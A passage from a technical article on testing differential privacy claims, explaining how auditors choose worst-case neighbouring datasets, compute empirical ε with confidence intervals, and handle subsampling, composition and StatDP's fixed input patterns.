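# Finding worst-case neighbouring datasets when testing differential privacy

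## What a test of differential privacy checks, and why the choice of datasets matters

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for releasing results computed from personal data. An algorithm meets the standard if adding or deleting any one person's record barely changes how likely each possible output is, so the output reveals little about whether that person's data was included. Algorithms achieve this with randomness, typically by adding noise to a count, an average or the updates that train a model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) lists the 2020 US census, Apple's system for learning user preferences and Google's next-word prediction models among the uses of differential privacy.

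Such algorithms come with a proof of privacy, and either the proof or the code can be wrong. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) ran their own testing tool on 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. Nobody can spot a violation from a single output, because differential privacy is a requirement on the whole distribution of outputs, for every possible dataset. Testers have to run the algorithm many times on a few datasets and compare the results, so they will miss any bug that has no effect on those datasets.

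### The guarantee

The literature calls a randomised algorithm that takes a dataset and returns an output a mechanism, here M. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The parameter ε limits how much likelier any set of outputs can be on one dataset than on its neighbour. When δ = 0, the limit is a factor of e^ε, or about 2.72 at ε = 1, and the guarantee is called "pure" differential privacy. A positive δ allows a small additional difference in probability. The inequality must hold in both directions because D and D′ can swap places. The privacy loss for a single output is the logarithm of the ratio of its likelihood on D to its likelihood on D′, and pure differential privacy keeps that loss between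 −ε and ε.

*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) gives a formula that converts ε into a limit on an attacker's accuracy. If two neighbouring datasets are equally likely beforehand, an attacker who sees one output can correctly guess which dataset it came from with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1 and 88% at ε = 2.

The definition of differential privacy covers every set of outputs and every pair of neighbouring datasets. An attacker may therefore look for any feature of the output, however odd, and the datasets may be ones that no organisation would ever hold. *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* (2026), a test of two generators of synthetic data, used one dataset of ten identical records, [0, 0, 0], and a second with the record [1, 1, 1] added. This pair is a fair test even though real data never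 look like that, because a mechanism that leaks too much on it breaks the guarantee, no matter how well it protects people in ordinary data.

### Which datasets count as neighbours

Two rules for neighbouring datasets are common. Under add/remove, one dataset is the other plus one record. Under substitution (also called "edit", "swap" or "bounded"), the datasets are the same size and one record has a different value. A substitution amounts to one removal and one addition, so a given ε is typically twice as strong a guarantee under substitution as under add/remove, as Annamalai and colleagues note.

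A tester who confuses the add/remove and substitution rules can wrongly conclude that a correct mechanism fails. Suppose a mechanism adds up values between −1 and 1 and releases the sum with noise that gives ε = 1 under add/remove, where one person can change the sum by at most 1. Substituting a 1 for a −1 changes the sum by 2, so a tester who uses substitution would measure an ε of 2. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026) therefore treats the neighbouring rule as part of the claim under test, which the auditor must specify before testing.

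Many testing tools skip the records and work directly with query answers. In *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2018) write the two inputs as, for example, [0, 0] and [1, 1], which are the answers a pair of queries gives on two neighbouring datasets. For most mechanisms, they allow all the answers to differ, each by at most 1, because one person may count towards every query. For a histogram, only one answer may differ, because each person falls into one cell. The rule for most mechanisms is convenient but slightly too broad. Lyu, Su and Li (2016) point out in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* that if the queries count people, adding one person can only raise the answers or leave them unchanged. A pair such as [1, 1] and [2, 0] therefore cannot arise by adding or removing one person, though it can arise by replacing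 one person with another.

### Sensitivity and the mechanisms that recur

The sensitivity of a query is the largest change in its exact answer between neighbouring datasets. When a query returns several numbers, the size of the change depends on how distance is measured. If five counts can all change by 1 at once, the L1 sensitivity (the sum of the absolute changes) is 5 and the L2 sensitivity (the straight-line distance) is √5, about 2.24.

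The Laplace mechanism adds noise with density e^(−|x|/b)/(2b) to each answer, where the scale b is the L1 sensitivity divided by ε. Shifting the exact answer by the full sensitivity then multiplies the density at any output by at most e^ε, so the mechanism satisfies pure ε-differential privacy. The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise calibrated to the L2 sensitivity. It needs δ > 0 because the ratio between the densities of two shifted normal distributions grows without limit in the tails. Noisy max adds noise to each count in a list and releases only the position of the largest noisy count.

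The sparse vector technique takes a long series of queries and reports only whether each answer is above or below a threshold. It adds noise to the threshold and to each answer, compares the two, and stops once it has reported "above" c times. The "below" reports do not add to the privacy loss. The technique is easy to get wrong. Lyu and colleagues compared six versions, including their own, and only two satisfy ε-differential privacy as claimed. A third version leaves a factor of c out of the noise on the answers, so its actual ε is (1 + 6c)/4 times the claimed one, or about 75 times at c = 50. The remaining three do not satisfy the definition for any finite ε. One of them releases the noisy answer where it should report only "above". The other two never stop, and one of those adds no noise to the answers. Researchers had published all six versions as private, so the faulty ones have become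 standard test cases for testing tools.

DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) trains a machine-learning model in steps. At each step, it computes a gradient for each example in a batch, a vector describing how that example would change the model. It shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed length C, sums the gradients, adds Gaussian noise scaled to C, and uses the result to update the model. The shrinking, called clipping, bounds the sensitivity because no example can contribute a gradient longer than C to the sum.

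### Running a test

The basic test has changed little since the work of Ding and colleagues. The tester picks neighbouring datasets D and D′, runs the mechanism many times on each, picks a set S of outputs, and counts how often the output falls in S for each dataset. If the two frequencies differ by more than the claimed ε allows, and by more than chance can explain, the claim is false.

For example, a mechanism might count the people in a dataset who have a certain illness and add Laplace noise. The sensitivity is 1 and the claimed ε is 1, so the noise should have scale 1, but a programmer has mistakenly set it to 0.5. The tester chooses a dataset D with no patients, a neighbour D′ with one patient added, and the set S of outputs that are 1 or more. In 1,000 runs on each dataset, 500 outputs might fall in S for D′ and 68 for D. The raw ratio is then 7.35, and its natural logarithm is 2.0,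 well above the claimed ε of 1.

That figure is only an estimate, and another thousand runs would give a slightly different one. To get a bound that holds with known confidence, most testers use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which works from the binomial distribution itself and needs no normal approximation. After k hits in n runs, the upper limit is the probability at which k or fewer hits would turn up just γ/2 of the time, and the lower limit mirrors it. In terms of the beta distribution, the upper limit is Beta⁻¹(1 − γ/2; k + 1, n − k) and the lower limit is Beta⁻¹(γ/2; k, n − k + 1). The tester takes the lower limit for the larger probability and the upper limit for the smaller one. Each can fail with probability γ/2, so both hold with confidence 1 − γ, and

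empirical ε = ln((lower limit on D′ − δ) / upper limit on D).

With γ = 0.05 and δ = 0, the 500 hits give a lower limit of 0.469 and the 68 hits an upper limit of 0.085. The empirical ε is 1.70. The tester can say with 95% confidence that the mechanism does not satisfy ε-differential privacy for any ε below 1.70, so the claim of 1 fails. (Half the noise means twice the ε, so the correct figure here is 2.)

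If the same tester adds a healthy person to D instead of a patient, the exact count is 0 on both datasets, so the two output distributions are identical. The hits might come out as 68 and 71. The lower limit on one side is then below the upper limit on the other, so the logarithm is negative and the empirical ε is 0. The code has the same bug as before, but the test misses it with the same 2,000 runs.

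The better pair is obvious in so simple a case, but it is harder to choose for other bugs. Kong, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2023), in *DP-Auditorium*, include a faulty mechanism that releases the average of n values with Laplace noise of scale 2/(nε). Under add/remove, n is itself private, and the scale of the noise reveals it. Suppose D holds n zeros and D′ holds one more. Dividing the two densities shows that the privacy loss exceeds ε only for outputs further from zero than 2 + (2/ε)·ln((n + 1)/n). On D, such outputs have probability e^(−nε)·(n/(n + 1))^n. At ε = 1, that is 18% when n = 1 and about 1 in 57,000 when n = 10. At n = 100, a tester would never see one. A tester who used a realistic dataset of zeros, with hundreds of records, would therefore pass this mechanism every time. González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues (2025), in *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, tested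 it on the pair {0} and {0, 1}, with a claimed ε of 0.01, and detected the violation after 331 observations on average.

The number of runs also limits what a tester can find. Jagielski and colleagues consider the best possible case with 500 runs per dataset at 99% confidence, in which every output from one dataset lands in S and no output from the other does. The confidence limits are then 0.989 and 0.011, and the empirical ε, calculated from the unrounded limits, is 4.54. No choice of datasets can give a higher result with this many runs and this confidence level. For DP-SGD, if the tester sees only the finished model, each run requires a complete training, so a tester can do few runs and try very few pairs of datasets.

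If a tester tries many output sets S on the same samples and reports the highest bound, that bound is partly due to luck. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found this mistake in several published audits. When they recomputed the results, the uncorrected bounds exceeded the theoretical limit up to four times more often than the stated confidence permits, and valid bounds were 5% to 93% smaller. One remedy is to choose S on part of the samples and compute the bound on the rest. Another is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among all the candidates. Choosing the best of many dataset pairs introduces the same bias and needs the same precautions. Ding and colleagues' earlier tool addresses both by selecting a pair and an output set together, then testing that choice on fresh runs.

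### Two separate problems

Kong and colleagues divide testing into measuring the distance between two output distributions and finding the neighbouring datasets that make this distance largest. Their Python library has a separate component for each task, called testers and dataset finders. The dataset finder proposes a pair, and the tester estimates the distance in both directions. If either estimate exceeds a threshold, the program reports a violation; otherwise it tries another pair, up to a set number of trials. González and colleagues list the same two steps in the opposite order, first identifying the worst-case pair (roughly, the one on which the mechanism leaks most) and then testing the guarantee on it while keeping the false-alarm rate below a chosen level.

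The second step has improved a lot. On another faulty averaging mechanism, González and colleagues' test needed 192 observations on average to detect the fault, while one of the earlier library's testers had missed it with 500,000. But they fixed the pair of datasets by hand, and even a more sensitive test will miss a violation that the chosen pair doesn't reveal. They list the fixed pair among their method's limitations and say they would ideally combine the method with a procedure that finds a worst-case pair.

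For the same reason, a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. A failed test refutes the claim, up to the small error rate that the tester chose. It also produces a pair of datasets and an output set that violate the inequality. Lu, Munoz and colleagues (2022), in *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, call these a witness, and anyone can check a witness by running the mechanism again. A pass is evidence only about the pairs that the tester tried. Kong and colleagues say that passing is not enough to accept the guarantee. Annamalai and colleagues write that when the auditor finds no violation, users can be assured of the guarantee at some level of confidence, such as 95%. That seems too strong, because the 95% limits how often the test fails a correct mechanism, not how often it passes a faulty one, as the healthy person in the example above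 shows. More runs on the same pair cannot rule out violations on other pairs, and there are proofs that testing from outputs alone cannot do so in general.

The value of a test depends heavily on how the tester finds pairs, and there are four main approaches. The simplest is to try a fixed list of patterns, such as five query answers that all rise by 1, or a grid of small inputs, and keep whichever pair shows the largest difference. A tester who knows how the mechanism works can instead derive the pair on paper, by working out which change to one record shifts the output distribution most. In numerical optimisation, a search program adjusts the datasets to increase the measured difference. In machine learning, where a dataset may hold millions of records, testers usually keep the data as they are and insert a canary, which is a record (or a gradient standing in for one) crafted or drawn at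 random so that its presence is easy to detect.

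## What exactly a worst-case pair is

To rank pairs of datasets, a tester needs a number for how far apart a mechanism's two output distributions are, and the (ε, δ) inequality supplies one. Fix ε and look for the set S of outputs that makes P[M(D) ∈ S] − e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] as large as possible. The best S contains every output whose privacy loss exceeds ε. For a mechanism with separate possible outputs y, the largest value is

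H_ε(D‖D′) = Σ_y max(0, P[M(D) = y] − e^ε · P[M(D′) = y]).

For continuous outputs, the sum becomes an integral over densities. The sum or integral is called the hockey-stick divergence because the graph of max(0, x − e^ε) is flat and then rises. It equals the smallest δ for which the inequality holds for this pair in this direction.

Zhu, Dong and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function*, restate the whole guarantee in these terms. A mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy exactly when

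sup H_ε(D‖D′) ≤ δ,

where the supremum, the smallest number that no pair exceeds, runs over all neighbouring datasets. As ε rises, the supremum falls and traces a curve, which *Counting on Dummies* (2026) calls the privacy profile of the mechanism.

Auditors usually fix δ and report ε. The pair ε of D and D′ is the smallest ε at which H_ε(D‖D′) and H_ε(D′‖D) are both at most δ. The true ε is the supremum of the pair ε over all neighbouring pairs, and a worst-case pair is one whose pair ε equals the true ε.

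A mechanism may have no worst-case pair. Suppose a mechanism adds up n values between 0 and 1 and releases the sum with Laplace noise of scale n/(n − 1). Under substitution, both datasets have the same size, so the noise may depend on n. At δ = 0, the largest pair ε for size n is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 at n = 2 and 0.99 at n = 100. The true ε is 1. No pair reaches it, but a tester can get as close as they like by using larger datasets.

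### Four values of ε

A test report involves four different values of ε:

empirical ε ≤ pair ε ≤ true ε ≤ claimed ε.

The first inequality holds at the confidence level the tester chose. The second always holds, and the third holds only if the designer's claim is correct. *Statistical Quantification of Differential Privacy* (Askin, Kutta and Dette, 2021) sets out the middle of this chain for pure differential privacy. Each pair of neighbouring datasets has a privacy loss for each output set. The pair ε is the largest loss over all output sets, and the true ε is the largest pair ε over all pairs of neighbouring datasets.

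The empirical ε falls short of the pair ε partly because the number of runs is limited. In the earlier example of a patient count with half the required noise, the pair ε was 2, and 1,000 runs per dataset gave an empirical ε of 1.70. With 100,000 runs, it would be about 1.97. The other cause is a poor choice of output set. If the tester had chosen "the output is above 0", the true frequencies would be 93% with the patient and 50% without, and the result could not exceed 0.62 however many runs were used. The opposite event, an output of 0 or less, has frequencies of 7% and 50%, which give the full value of 2. An audit should therefore use both an event and its complement. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) computes a bound from each and reports the larger, or 0 if neither is positive.

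The pair ε is lower than the true ε when the tester has picked a weak pair, as in the earlier test that added a healthy person, where the pair ε is 0. A tester who keeps one dataset fixed and varies only the changed record can find at most the largest pair ε among that dataset's neighbours, which Askin and colleagues call the data-centric privacy level. This can be far below the true ε. For example, a mechanism might release the median of 101 values between 0 and 1 with Laplace noise. If all the values are 0, replacing any one of them leaves the median at 0, so every neighbour of this dataset gives a pair ε of 0. If there are 51 zeros and 50 ones, changing a single 0 to a 1 moves the median from 0 to 1, and the pair ε equals the true ε.

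The true ε can in turn be lower than the claimed ε because the proof is loose. Many proofs track the Rényi divergence, a kind of average of the privacy loss that is easy to add up over many steps, and convert the total into ε and δ at the end. Zhu and colleagues show that this conversion can overstate ε. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to the sensitivity, the true ε at δ = 0.3 is 0.277, but no valid conversion can give less than 0.471, because another mechanism satisfies the same Rényi bound and has that ε. Even with a worst-case pair and unlimited runs, an auditor would therefore find an ε at least 41% below the claim.

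An auditor who reports an empirical ε of 1.2 against a claimed ε of 4 can't tell from those two numbers whether there were too few runs, the output set was poorly chosen, the pair was weak or the proof was loose.

### Gaussian noise: every extreme pair is equally bad

The search for a worst-case pair is easiest when a mechanism adds Gaussian noise to a sum. Suppose the exact sums on D and D′ differ by a vector v. The two output distributions are then normal, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction and with centres a distance |v| apart. The noise looks the same from every angle, so the direction of v makes no difference. The records that D and D′ share make no difference either, since they move both centres together. Writing μ = |v|/σ and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the divergence is

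H_ε = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

The divergence grows with μ at every ε, so any pair at the maximum distance is a worst-case pair for all ε. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact. With σ and the sensitivity both 1, the divergence at ε = 1 is 0.127 for a pair at full distance and 0.007 for a pair at half that distance. The tester only has to find a record that changes the sum by the maximum allowed amount.

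Laplace noise lacks this symmetry. Suppose a mechanism releases two numbers, each with Laplace noise of scale 1, and one person can change them by a total of 1. The pair ε at δ = 0 is 1 whether one number moves by 1 or both move by 0.5. At ε = 0, however, the divergence is 0.39 when one number moves by 1 and 0.24 when both move by 0.5.

### A survey: the worst pair depends on ε

In other mechanisms, the worst pair at one ε is harmless at another. Suppose each person in a survey answers one yes/no question, about either health or income. Which question each person answered is public, and neighbouring datasets differ in one person's answer. The mechanism applies randomised response to each health answer, reporting the true answer with probability e/(1 + e), about 0.731, and the opposite answer otherwise. It publishes each income answer unchanged with probability 0.01 and otherwise publishes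 a blank.

Changing a health answer gives a divergence of 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462 at ε = 0. The divergence falls to 0 at ε = 1, because randomised response with these probabilities satisfies pure differential privacy with exactly ε = 1. Changing an income answer gives 0.01 at every ε, because a published answer reveals with certainty which of the two datasets was used. The health pair is worse when ε is below about 0.986 and the income pair is worse above that, so no pair is worst at every ε.

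The same thing happens if the tester fixes δ. At δ = 0.005, the income pair has an infinite pair ε, because no finite ε allows a leak that occurs 1% of the time. At δ = 0.02, the guarantee allows that leak, so the pair ε for income is 0, while for health it is 0.97. A tester has to know the claim's δ before looking for a pair.

Zhu and colleagues give a less artificial case, a mechanism that releases an exact answer only if the answer looks stable. It counts how many records would have to change before one further change could alter the answer, adds Laplace noise to that count, and releases the answer if the noisy count is high enough. On stable datasets, neighbours differ only in the noisy count, which leaks a little information on every run, and a pair of this kind sets the privacy curve at low ε. A pair of unstable datasets sets the curve at high ε, because the mechanism almost always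 releases nothing on them but has a small probability of releasing an exact answer that differs between the neighbours.

### A faulty average: every pair fails, but few are easy to expose

Another difficulty is that many pairs can be worst-case at once, as with the faulty average from Kong and colleagues' library, whose noise has scale 2/(nε). If the claimed ε is 1, D contains n zeros and D′ contains n + 1 zeros, then the privacy loss at output x is |x|/2 − ln((n + 1)/n), which grows without limit as |x| grows. At δ = 0 the pair ε is therefore infinite for every n, so all these pairs are worst-case under the definition.

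They are far from equal once δ is positive. Integrating the densities gives

H_ε(D‖D′) = e^(−nε) · (n/(n + 1))^n / (n + 1),

and solving for ε at δ = 0.00001 gives the third column of this table.

| Zeros in D (n) | Pair ε at δ = 0 | Pair ε at δ = 0.00001 | Chance of a loss above 1 in one run on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 10.1 | 0.18 |
| 10 | infinite | 0.82 | 0.00002 |
| 100 | infinite | 0.06 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |

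At δ = 0.00001, even the pair with ten zeros satisfies the claim of ε = 1, because its huge losses occur only at outputs that almost never appear, as shown in the last column, which comes from the earlier calculation.

The worst-case pair may therefore not be the pair that takes the fewest runs to expose. In the survey at δ = 0, the income pair has an infinite pair ε and the health pair has a pair ε of 1. In 1,000 runs on each dataset, a tester would expect about ten published income answers, enough for an empirical ε of only 0.27 at 95% confidence. The health pair would give about 0.86. A tester who kept the pair with the higher empirical ε would discard the income pair, which is the one that breaks the guarantee. With 100,000 runs on each dataset, the income pair would reach about 5.5 and correctly rank above the health pair.

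### Dominating pairs and point privacy

Most privacy proofs avoid the search for datasets by using a dominating pair. Zhu and colleagues define it as two distributions, P and Q, whose hockey-stick divergence is at least as large as that between the mechanism's output distributions on any neighbouring datasets, at every ε, including negative values. P and Q need not come from the mechanism. For example, two distributions with no outputs in common dominate every mechanism, but they give no useful privacy bound. A dominating pair is tight if its divergence equals the supremum over neighbouring datasets at every ε.

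Zhu and colleagues prove that every mechanism has a tight dominating pair. The supremum of the divergence over neighbouring datasets, as a function of e^ε, is a convex, decreasing curve that starts at 1 and never drops below 1 − e^ε or 0. They show that any curve with these properties is the divergence of some pair of distributions, and construct such a pair on the interval from 0 to 1.

In the survey, four made-up outputs are enough. Let P give them probabilities of 0.01, 0.721, 0.269 and 0, and let Q give them the same probabilities in reverse order. The divergence is 0.462 at ε = 0, which matches the health pair, and 0.01 at ε = 1, which matches the income pair. But no respondent's answer produces these four outputs. A designer can still use P and Q to prove an upper limit on the leak, but an auditor cannot present them as a witness because there are no datasets to run the mechanism on.

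Zhu and colleagues reserve "worst-case pair of datasets" for neighbours whose output distributions form a tight dominating pair. This is stricter than matching the true ε at one δ. The Gaussian pairs at full distance meet this definition, but nothing in the survey does. The terms are easy to confuse because *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (2026) also calls dominating pairs "worst-case" distributions, even if no datasets produce them.

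An auditor works with only a few real datasets. In *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting*, Shi and Ma (2025) call a guarantee that holds at one specified pair "point" differential privacy. Full differential privacy is point privacy at every neighbouring pair. They treat point privacy as a building block, but prove that, without assumptions about the output distributions, no auditor can reliably both pass the mechanisms that satisfy even this guarantee and catch those that don't.

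Some methods that are meant to measure a mechanism's privacy measure point privacy in practice. *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting* (Askin, Dette and colleagues, 2025) estimates an entire curve of the errors an attacker must make, but leaves the choice of datasets to "simple heuristics". The paper proves that the estimate converges to the chosen pair's curve as the number of runs grows. This is the mechanism's own curve only if that pair is worst at every point, and the survey shows that such a pair may not exist.

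### Direction

The divergence from D to D′ can differ greatly from the divergence from D′ to D. For the faulty average, the loss has no limit when the smaller dataset comes first, but it is at most ln((n + 1)/n) when the larger one does. At n = 1 that bound is 0.69, which is within the claimed limit.

The more important case is DP-SGD with Poisson subsampling, which includes each record in a batch independently with probability γ. Suppose D contains only zeros, D′ has an extra record with value 1, and the mechanism sums the batch and adds Gaussian noise. On D, the output is normal with centre 0. On D′, it is a mixture of two normal distributions, with centre 1 when the batch includes the extra record and centre 0 when it doesn't. The "remove" direction puts the mixture first in the pair. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) describes this direction as limiting how visible a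 person's presence is. The loss is unbounded because large outputs are much more likely when the record is there. The "add" direction puts the single normal distribution first and limits how visible a person's absence is. Here the loss never exceeds −ln(1 − γ), or about 0.01 at γ = 0.01, because even on D′ the batch leaves the extra record out with probability 1 − γ.

Specialists also mix up the two directions. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) points out that a lemma in earlier work swaps them, apparently because of a typo, although the proof has them the right way round.

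Direction also limits when a strict worst-case pair can exist. Under a symmetric rule such as add/remove, a pair that dominates all neighbouring pairs must also dominate its own reversal. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) concludes that the pair must have the same curve in both directions. With Poisson subsampling the two curves differ, so no pair can be worst at every ε, positive and negative.

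### The neighbouring rule and the other records

Under add/remove, one person changes a step of DP-SGD the most by contributing a gradient of the full clipped length C. Under substitution, the worst pair replaces a gradient of length C with its negative, which moves the sum of gradients by 2C. For one step on the full dataset, with noise of standard deviation C and δ = 0.00001, the true ε is 4.4 under add/remove and 10.0 under substitution.

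That is more than the usual doubling. The standard conversion doubles ε but also multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε, which is about 81 here, so keeping δ fixed requires a larger ε.

In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Jälkö and colleagues (2026) simulated 500 steps of DP-SGD 25,000 times for each estimate, using a pair of datasets whose differing records had opposite gradients and setting all other gradients to zero. At sampling rates of 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, the empirical ε exceeded the theoretical limit for add/remove and came close to the one for substitution. A library's add/remove figure therefore overstates the protection for someone whose membership is known and whose label or other attribute is the secret. The result is consistent with the add/remove guarantee, because the two datasets are not neighbours under that rule.

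The worst pair can also depend on the records that D and D′ share. With Poisson subsampling, the shared records should all be zeros. With fixed-size batches, an extra record pushes another one out of the batch, so the worst case is a record of value 1 among records of value −1, which moves the sum by 2 rather than 1. For 10,000 steps with a sampling rate of 0.001, a noise multiplier of 0.8 and δ = 0.000001, Lebeda and colleagues found an ε of 0.96 with Poisson subsampling and 15.26 with fixed-size batches. A tester who audited fixed-size batches with zeros as the shared records would miss most of that privacy loss. Lebeda and colleagues report that Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela (2020) used zeros in this way under substitution and wrongly concluded that the two sampling schemes have the same privacy curve.

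Some implementations combine the two behaviours. *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling* (2025) analyses Poisson subsampling with a cap on the batch size. If the batch has room, an extra record adds one gradient. If the batch is full, the extra record can displace another, which doubles the sensitivity.

### Repeated steps

DP-SGD runs its noisy step thousands of times, and the guarantee has to cover all the outputs together. Lebeda and colleagues show that the worst pair for one step may not be the worst for the whole sequence, even when the sequence has only two steps.

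Their example is a mechanism that outputs a single bit. If every record in the batch is 0, the bit is 0 with probability 3/4; otherwise it is 1 with probability 3/4. The batch includes each record with probability 1/2. Let D contain only zeros and let D′ have one extra record with value 1. The bit is 0 with probability 3/4 on D, but with probability 1/2 on D′, because the extra record is in the batch half the time. The table gives the divergence in each direction, after one run and after two.

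| | ε = 0.29 | ε = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| One run, add direction | 0.083 | 0 |
| One run, remove direction | 0.167 | 0 |
| Two runs, add direction | 0.229 | 0.063 |
| Two runs, remove direction | 0.167 | 0.125 |

After one run, the remove direction is at least as bad as the add direction at every ε ≥ 0. After two runs, the add direction is worse at ε = 0.29 and the remove direction at ε = 0.69.

The reason is that composition also depends on the curve at negative ε, which a single-step analysis usually ignores. Losses add up over independent runs, so a negative loss in one run can offset a positive loss in another. In this example, the remove direction has the larger divergence for positive ε, but at ε = −0.51 its divergence is 0.40, against 0.45 for the add direction. This is why the definition of a dominating pair includes negative values of ε. With that requirement, Zhu and colleagues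 prove that if P and Q dominate one step, then k independent draws from P and k from Q dominate the composition of k steps, even when each step depends on earlier outputs.

The bound may no longer be tight when a mechanism runs more than once. If the survey mechanism runs twice on the same answers, two draws from its tight dominating pair give a divergence of 0.343 at ε = 1, while the worst real pair, which differs in a health answer, gives 0.338. The dominating pair combines the risks of a health answer and an income answer, but no respondent has both risks.

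Under add/remove, the remedy for the subsampled Gaussian and Laplace mechanisms is to compute the whole sequence once for each direction and take the larger result, as Google's differential privacy library does. Substitution with fixed-size batches is harder. Lebeda and colleagues consider two records, a batch of one, and two queries with Laplace noise. The shared record is −1 on both queries. The other record can be 1 on both queries in one dataset and −1 on both in its neighbour, which gives two comparisons, one in each order. It can also be 1 and then −1 in one dataset, and −1 and then 1 in the other, which gives a third. Each of the three is the worst for some range of ε. With k steps there are k + 1 such combinations to check, and nobody has proved that the worst case is always among them.

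The third comparison is realistic for DP-SGD, because a record's gradient changes as the model does. An auditor who inserts a record with the same gradient at every step may therefore miss the worst case under substitution. This may not be a problem for Gaussian noise. Lebeda and colleagues conjecture that the remove direction remains the worst after any number of steps with Poisson subsampling under add/remove, and that the corresponding curve also holds for substitution with fixed-size batches. They searched a wide range of parameters for a counterexample to the add/remove conjecture and found none, but they have no proof.

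## Fixed patterns and grids: StatDP and DP-Sniper

The simplest way to look for a bad pair of datasets is to list a few likely ones and test them all. StatDP, built by Ding and colleagues, does this with seven patterns. It tests pure differential privacy and is meant for developers who want to know quickly whether a new version of a mechanism is broken. When a claim fails, StatDP gives the developer a witness to study, which Ding and colleagues call a counterexample. The inputs are short lists of query answers, as described earlier, and the user has to specify how those answers may differ between neighbouring datasets.

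### The seven patterns

The table lists the patterns at length 5. The last column gives the pair ε, at δ = 0, for a correct noisy max mechanism with Laplace noise of scale 2/ε and a true ε of 1.5. These values come from integrating the noise densities to find the probability that each count has the largest noisy value.

| Pattern | D | D′ | Change it stands for | Pair ε for noisy max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
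| One Above | [1, 1, 1, 1, 1] | [2, 1, 1, 1, 1] | One answer rises | 0.62 |
| One Below | [1, 1, 1, 1, 1] | [0, 1, 1, 1, 1] | One answer falls | 0.73 |
| One Above Rest Below | [1, 1, 1, 1, 1] | [2, 0, 0, 0, 0] | One rises and the others fall | 1.03 |
| One Below Rest Above | [1, 1, 1, 1, 1] | [0, 2, 2, 2, 2] | One falls and the others rise | 1.48 |
| Half Half | [1, 1, 1, 1, 1] | [0, 0, 0, 2, 2] | About half fall and the rest rise | 1.00 |
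| All Above & All Below | [1, 1, 1, 1, 1] | [2, 2, 2, 2, 2] | All move together | 0 |
| X Shape | [1, 1, 0, 0, 0] | [0, 0, 1, 1, 1] | The answers start unequal; some fall and others rise | 1.02 |

One Below Rest Above is the only pattern that comes close to the true ε. It lowers the first count by 2 relative to each of the others, so the chance that the first count is the largest after noise is added falls from 20% to 4.6%. All Above reveals nothing, because adding 1 to every count leaves their ranking unchanged and noisy max releases only the position of the largest noisy count.

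The patterns rank very differently for a faulty noisy max that releases the winning value instead of its position. The best pair is five 1s against five 0s. The released value is below 0 only if all five noisy counts are. With the same noise as before, this happens in 3.1% of runs when the true counts are all 0 and in 0.07% when they are all 1. The privacy loss is 3.75, against a claimed ε of 1.5. A tester who kept only the best pattern for the correct mechanism would miss the best one for the faulty version.

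Ding and colleagues use each pattern at lengths 5 and 10. For noisy max, the longer version of One Below Rest Above raises the pair ε to 1.50. The starting values matter too. Askin and colleagues ran noisy max on six counts of 0 and tried every neighbour of that dataset. Their lower bounds settled at about half the true ε of 1.5. A count of 0 cannot fall, so no two counts can move apart by more than 1. If the counts start at 1, one can rise while another falls.

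In four of the seven patterns, some answers rise while others fall. Lyu and colleagues' point about counting queries implies that adding or removing one person cannot cause such a change when the queries count people. A tester checking an add/remove claim for counts should therefore keep only One Above, One Below and All Above & All Below. The true ε of this noisy max is 0.75 for counts under add/remove, so a test with the full list would give almost double the true value.

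### Choosing the other arguments

Some mechanisms take further arguments, such as the threshold in the sparse vector technique and the number of "above" reports after which it stops. A badly chosen threshold can hide a bug. If the threshold is 1,000 and all the answers are 1 or 2, nearly every report will be "below" on both datasets.

StatDP finds these arguments by symbolic execution, tracing the code with unknowns in place of concrete values and collecting the conditions each step imposes. It sets all noise to zero and traces the program on D and D′ together. At each branch, it adds the condition that the two runs take different paths. A solver looks for arguments that meet as many of these conditions as possible. For five 1s against five 2s, it returns a threshold between 1 and 2, so the two runs take different paths at every query. For arguments that affect the noise, StatDP uses the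 value that gives the least noise, because the test then needs fewer runs.

This step needs the source code, so Ding and colleagues call their method "semi-black-box". The preference for low noise can also make violations harder to detect. For the sparse vector technique, the method sets c, the number of "above" reports, to 1. The faulty version that leaves c out of the noise formula has the same noise at every c, but its violation grows with c. Choosing c = 1 therefore doesn't reduce the noise, and it makes the violation as small as possible, with a privacy loss 1.75 times the claimed value.

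### Scoring every candidate, then testing the winner again

For each pair, StatDP runs the mechanism 100,000 times on both datasets and tries many output sets, which depend on the type of output. For a list of "above" and "below" reports, the tool counts how many differ from the noise-free output and how many are of each kind. For a list of numbers, it tries intervals for each number and for the average, minimum and maximum.

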